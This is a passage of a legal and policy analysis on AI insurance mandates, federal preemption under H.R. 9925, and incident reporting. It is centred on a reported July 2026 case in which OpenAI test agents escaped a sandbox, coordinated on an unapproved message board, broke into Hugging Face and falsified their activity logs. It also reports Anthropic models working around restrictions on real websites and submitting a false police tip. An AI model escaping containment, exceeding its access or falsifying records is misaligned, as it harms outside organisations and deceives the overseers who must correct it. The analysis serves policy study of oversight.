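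Insurers have three main reasons to be cautious:

- **Losses could arrive together.** Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having a loss in the same year.
- **Past losses vary too widely to set a price.** They range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.
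- **Insurers cannot see how customers use AI.** Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models, which makes those models harder to evaluate.

Confidential incident reports to state agencies do little to fix the lack of data. CSIS therefore recommends an anonymized national incident database. Its study also recommends licensing independent verification organizations. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of these organizations, sponsored the study.

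Ordinary policies may still cover some AI losses without mentioning them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and employs Trout, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure falls under this "silent" cover. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

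The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 shows why silent cover is unreliable. Hugging Face has cyber insurance. But Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most cyber policies require an unauthorized human or malicious code that a human deployed, and it is unclear whether an AI agent acting alone would qualify.

Specialist insurers have begun to offer explicit AI cover, usually limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. A developer would need 400 policies of $50 million each to reach the $20 billion in Trout's test.

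### Proposals for compulsory insurance

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to make developers pay for risks too large to insure. Courts would award punitive damages when a model caused a limited harm that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and did $10 million in damage, and experts testified that the incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A court could add $100 million in punitive damages, which the developer would pay while it was still solvent. However, the amount depends on a probability nobody can measure well. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the right amount would be only $1 million.

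Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance, since the damages do not deter a firm that cannot pay them. According to Trout, Weil would prefer the insurance to pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. In the earlier example, the developer would then bear the whole cost of a $4 billion accident, which would limit moral hazard. But the accident would also push the developer close to bankruptcy before the insurer paid anything, which might lead it to take more risks.

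Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapted the nuclear model more directly. Developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, only the developer could be sued, and the law would cap what it owed. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay on their own and require them to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies build without making them more careful. If losses exceeded the cap, victims would depend on the government, as they do under the nuclear cap.

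Trout's later article supports a narrower requirement that would cover only catastrophic risks, encourage a specialized insurer (ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own), and forbid developers from relying on a captive alone. One insurer serving the whole industry would not have to compete by lowering its safety standards, and it could fund research that benefits every developer. Trout expects insurance to improve safety mainly because the insurer would be outside the race between AI companies.

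Experience with cyber insurance suggests caution. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. CSIS attributes this failure to missing data and verification tools, which AI insurers also lack. A single mutual insurer owned by AI companies might avoid price competition, but its members would be rivals with good reasons to hide their methods from one another.

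For larger losses, CSIS favors layers of coverage like those in the nuclear system. A July 2026 industry report outlined about $500 million in private coverage per developer, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that. If five developers shared a $20 billion charge equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the maximum charge per reactor in the nuclear system. They would owe it just as customers and investors were reacting to the disaster.

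The law would also need to define clearly which events release the money. A reactor accident happens in a known place, but an AI failure could affect thousands of businesses over several months. CSIS warns of disputes like the one that followed the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in losses. They settled in January 2024.

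### Model weights after a bankruptcy

A bankrupt developer would still have model weights that thieves or hostile governments might want, and its security staff would be looking for other jobs. Neither the state frontier laws nor H.R. 9925 names anyone to guard the weights or sets aside money for it. The developer's own framework includes a duty to protect the weights, but a company with no cash may be unable to carry it out.

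Two provisions of H.R. 9925 would help if somebody bought the model. A large developer would have to update its disclosure statement by the date it transferred ownership of a frontier model, so the Under Secretary would learn of the sale. Any emergency order the Secretary of Commerce had already issued would also bind the developer's successors.

An investment fund that bought the weights in a bankruptcy sale might escape the bill's other duties, because it would not count as a frontier developer unless it trained the model further. But Section 9's wider definition includes a company that "owns" a model, so the fund could claim protection from state rules without any federal duty to publish a framework or report a theft.

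A financial-responsibility rule could reduce this danger by requiring developers to set aside money to wind down safely. If guarding the weights cost $50 million a year and selling or deleting them took two years, a developer could place $100 million in a trust that its other creditors could not reach. Reactor owners must similarly insure the cleanup of their own sites.

### Whether a state insurance duty would survive Section 9

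Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but not a duty to buy insurance. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the section "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies," and the Act has no rules on insurance, capital or bonds. The bill would give verification organizations immunity from most lawsuits but give developers none. A state could argue that Congress therefore expected victims to sue developers, and that insurance helps ensure developers can pay the damages.

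A developer would rely on the definition of outside auditing, which includes requirements to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model. If a state required a developer to file a certificate of insurance before each release, the developer could call that a certification or approval. The state would reply that the definition covers only requirements related to mitigating catastrophic risk, and that insurance pays for harm after it occurs.

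Supporters of compulsory insurance have made it harder for a state to argue that its mandate is meant to compensate victims rather than regulate safety. Trout supports a mandate mainly because insurers would make developers safer, and a developer could quote such arguments in court. A state would do better to declare in the law that its purpose is compensation, although an economic purpose like California's in *PG&E* counts for less against an express preemption clause.

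Inspections create a greater risk for the state. Section 9 covers requirements to give outsiders access to weights, code or test results for an assessment, and its transparency rule covers disclosures to any "other person," which would include an insurer. If state law required only a policy and the insurer insisted on an inspection, the state could argue that the insurer's contract, rather than state law, required it. The developer would answer that no insurer would sell a large policy without an inspection. The state could weaken this argument by also accepting a bond, a trust fund or a bank's letter of credit.

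| State rule | Likely result under Section 9 |
|---|---|
| Developers must be able to pay $1 billion, by insurance, bond, trust fund or approved self-insurance | Probably survives |
| Developers must hold minimum capital and file financial accounts | Probably survives, since the accounts do not describe how they manage catastrophic risk |
| Developers need a state official's approval of their coverage before releasing a model | Uncertain |
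| The insurer must inspect the developer's safety measures every year | Probably preempted |
| Every business whose products could cause $1 billion in harm must be insured | Probably survives as a general law, unless only AI developers meet the test |

State rules aimed at insurers, such as a ban on excluding catastrophic harm from policies sold to developers, would have extra protection from preemption. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 preserves state laws that regulate the business of insurance unless a federal statute specifically relates to insurance, and Section 9 does not mention insurance. The protection would be weaker for a law requiring developers to buy insurance, because such a law regulates the customer. Insurers could also respond to a ban on exclusions by no longer selling to developers.

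A state insurance duty should easily survive preemption under a federal floor like the one in Trahan's November outline, because the bill has no federal insurance duty to compare it with. A state would still be safer with an express savings clause.

Such a clause could start from the trucking statute's wording on insurance. For AI it would have to settle several further points:

- A state may require a developer to prove that it can pay for harm by insurance, a bond, capital or approved self-insurance, even if Section 9 would otherwise bar the rule.
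- A state may make that proof a condition of releasing or operating a model, and filing it does not count as a certification or registration.
- An insurer may inspect a developer as a condition of coverage. Congress would also have to say whether a state may require the inspection.
- No federal official may waive the state requirement, as with state reserve rules for multiple-employer health plans.
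- Victims keep their claims for damages under state law.

Developers would probably ask in return for a limit on the amount of insurance a state could require. If a state required $20 billion in insurance and accepted no other proof that a developer could pay claims, a company able to buy only $300 million could not legally release a model there.

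## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents: what reporting rules delivered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when the agents escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test.

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, so the break-in tested how well a state reporting law works in practice. The public learned of the break-in from sources other than reports under that law.

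### Who learned what, and how

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The FBI already knew about the intrusion by the time OpenAI noticed it, according to a Reuters report relayed in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

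- July 16: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems.
- July 21: OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.
- Early August: Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).
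- August 10: Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.
- August 24: The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI.
- August 26: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behavior.
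- October: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena.
- November 16: Bonta sued.

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed an SB 53 report. Any such report would be confidential, and California's first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

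The METR investigation gave the public the most detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. About 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local reports that the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

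OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. A regulator would most want to know these things, because they show whether the company was careful.

### Would the laws have required a report?

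Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three state laws could have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In a July LawAI commentary, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the break-in met all of these conditions. Public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had hidden what they were doing, but the falsified logs are good evidence that they had.

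SB 53 does not seem to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that it does. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability.

Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the harm fell far short of the mass injury or damage that the laws describe. A state could reply that the laws' definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. This incident involved both. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

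Snow reached his conclusion 16 days before METR published its report. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is true but leaves open whether the agents' deception made this incident reportable.

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would have applied more clearly because it covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not the loss of control causes harm. The bill does not define "loss of control," so a developer could dispute a borderline case. OpenAI would have had trouble disputing this one, since its agents left a closed environment and attacked another company.

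The table assumes that OpenAI had enough information to report by July 21, when it announced that the agents were its own. If it had that information earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier.

| Law | Report required? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable | California Office of Emergency Services | August 5 |
| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Arguable | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | July 24 |
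| SB 315, if it had been in force | Arguable | Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | July 24 |
| H.R. 9925, if Congress had passed it | Yes | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with access for state attorneys general who opted in | July 24 |

### What a report would have added

California would not have learned much from a report under SB 53. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met these requirements in four sentences, with less detail than it had already published.

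Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. They recommend giving agencies power to write more detailed reporting rules and to investigate. H.R. 9925 would do part of this by letting the Under Secretary require additional information by regulation.

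Even a detailed reporting rule depends on the developer noticing the incident, and in this case the victim noticed first. A company that does not watch its agents closely could comply while knowing very little.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the cost could protect large companies from smaller rivals, but accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

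An earlier report might have helped more than a detailed one. If the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May amounted to a loss of control, H.R. 9925 would have required a report weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who read it could have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on two older bodies of law, neither of which depends on SB 53's definition of an incident.

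The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

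The complaint includes facts that no public incident report had revealed. OpenAI told Bonta's office that, by its own count, it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were attacks on outsiders. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models accessed nonpublic data on Australian government websites in June 2026.

Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The penalties could be small. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be at most $400,000, which is less than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But the court could count more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement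 as a separate one.

The most important remedy is probably a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. The state wants the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 itself does not require these measures. If Bonta won, OpenAI would have to meet much the same requirements that it had asked the legislature to set for the industry.

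OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Pusateri as saying OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. Pusateri pointed to published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new way to identify when agents depart from instructions.

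Other labs' problems could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they would not excuse any misleading statements the state can prove it made. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs before the attack. The activity OpenAI detected in May could support him. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because the known harm fell on particular organizations and much of the danger to the wider public is still in the future. No court has ruled on either claim.

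### Whether Section 9 would have blocked the suit

Both claims would probably have survived under H.R. 9925 as introduced in the U.S. House. The bill's clause for general laws would protect California's unfair competition and nuisance laws because they apply to every kind of business.

The court order is more vulnerable to preemption because Section 9 also covers any "order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on developers in its three subject areas. An order to monitor agents and secure test environments should fall outside those areas, since it requires no disclosure, outside audit or report. If the judge also required OpenAI to notify the attorney general of every future escape and admit an outside inspector, OpenAI could argue that Section 9 bars both requirements, and that an order naming OpenAI plainly targets an AI developer. California would reply that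 the judge was only enforcing a general law.

OpenAI might also argue that a state court should not restrict testing when the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order. But the bill makes that power exclusive only among federal officials and does not mention state courts.

The October subpoena could have been more vulnerable than the suit. Section 9's transparency rule covers disclosure "to any State," so a developer that received a similar subpoena could refuse to answer parts of it. California would argue that a subpoena imposes no "new" obligation because the state's power to investigate businesses is general and long predates AI. This argument is good but untested, and a dispute over it could delay an investigation by months. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to Section 9 that preserves states' investigative powers.

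States without frontier AI laws would have the same interest in that sentence. Alabama has no such law but could still demand records from OpenAI. Mission Local reported that members of Congress also asked for key records, with little success.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days of OpenAI's announcement that their models had also acted on outside systems without permission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

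Anthropic disclosed more on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

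In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," Fortune reported. The website had marked the tip as spam, so the police had little chance of discovering its source themselves. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see an intruder in its systems.

Probably none of the laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip. Nobody was hurt, so the state laws would apply only if Claude had deceived Anthropic in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. Under H.R. 9925, Anthropic could argue that a model that misuses a website during a test is not out of control. Haiku is also a small model and may fall below the computing threshold. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

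A shorter deadline would not have solved the main problem either. If Anthropic took two months to find the tip, a 72-hour deadline would have started only after that. Unlike a state emergency agency, the Philadelphia police needed to know that a tip in their own files was false. Neither the three state laws nor the incident-reporting section of H.R. 9925 requires a developer to notify an organization affected by its model.

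A reporting rule that covered these events would need a broader definition, such as any case in which a model acts on an outside system without authorization. Arnold and Llerena propose similarly broad triggers, based on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or revealed a security failure. They would keep reports brief and let developers combine less urgent ones. A broad definition with a long form for every event could leave officials with too many minor cases to review.

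### The case for a federal recipient

The strongest argument for sending reports to the federal government is secrecy. A detailed account of how a model escaped its developer's controls could help someone attack that developer, or help another model's operator do the same thing deliberately. Each additional agency that holds the account gives thieves another place to steal it from. Federal agencies can classify reports and compare them with intelligence about foreign hackers. California accepts reports through a confidential channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but state officials generally cannot see the classified information that might explain an incident.

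Federal agencies also have technical experience that a state emergency office would struggle to match. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to play the central role when an incident raises national security concerns, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed the state's earlier, stronger safety bill, told Mission Local that a federal institute would be a better regulator.

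The third argument is that a single recipient of reports could form a national picture. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported a breakout in the same month, one office could see that the problem was common to the industry and warn other developers. This is only a small advantage over the states, because SB 53 requires reports wherever an incident happens, so California's emergency office would receive the same three reports. The federal government has a clearer advantage abroad, where it could contact Australia about the alleged access to its government websites. Arnold and Llerena also note that the EU's AI Act allows European officials to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

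These arguments support sending reports to a federal recipient, but not ending reports to the states. SB 53 already allows California to share incident reports with the federal government, although the sharing clause does not mention the summaries of risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticize restrictions of this kind because those summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security. California could amend the clause to cover the summaries and still receive its own reports.

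### Whether federal officials could use the reports

No federal law requires frontier developers to report safety incidents to CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements. H.R. 9925 would direct such reports to the new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to open a reporting channel. In the same 180 days, the Under Secretary would also have to write minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing verification organizations, and criteria for when a developer has substantially modified a model.

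The workload could then be considerable, because the Under Secretary would have to review every incident report from a frontier developer. Suppose five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the number OpenAI admitted to, though not necessarily in one year. If each report took an analyst a week, the 400 reports would require about nine full-time analysts. A federal department could afford that, but the analysts would need skills that AI companies pay very well for. They would also have to read the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks and oversee the verification organizations.

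Under the bill, large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the registration system. Funding for the analysts who read incident reports would depend on Congress's yearly spending decisions.

The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was also refusing to release information about the voluntary testing framework it created under the June executive order. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the order made the threshold for covered models classified. But a state cannot judge whether federal guidance is equivalent to its own rules without seeing the guidance. That could prevent California and New York from using their federal-equivalence clauses, even if the framework included good reporting rules.

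Under H.R. 9925, state attorneys general who opted in would see the incident reports. Everyone else would depend on the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress and the president, which would begin by January 2028 and contain only anonymized, combined information. Hugging Face could not learn from that report which developer's agents had attacked its systems.
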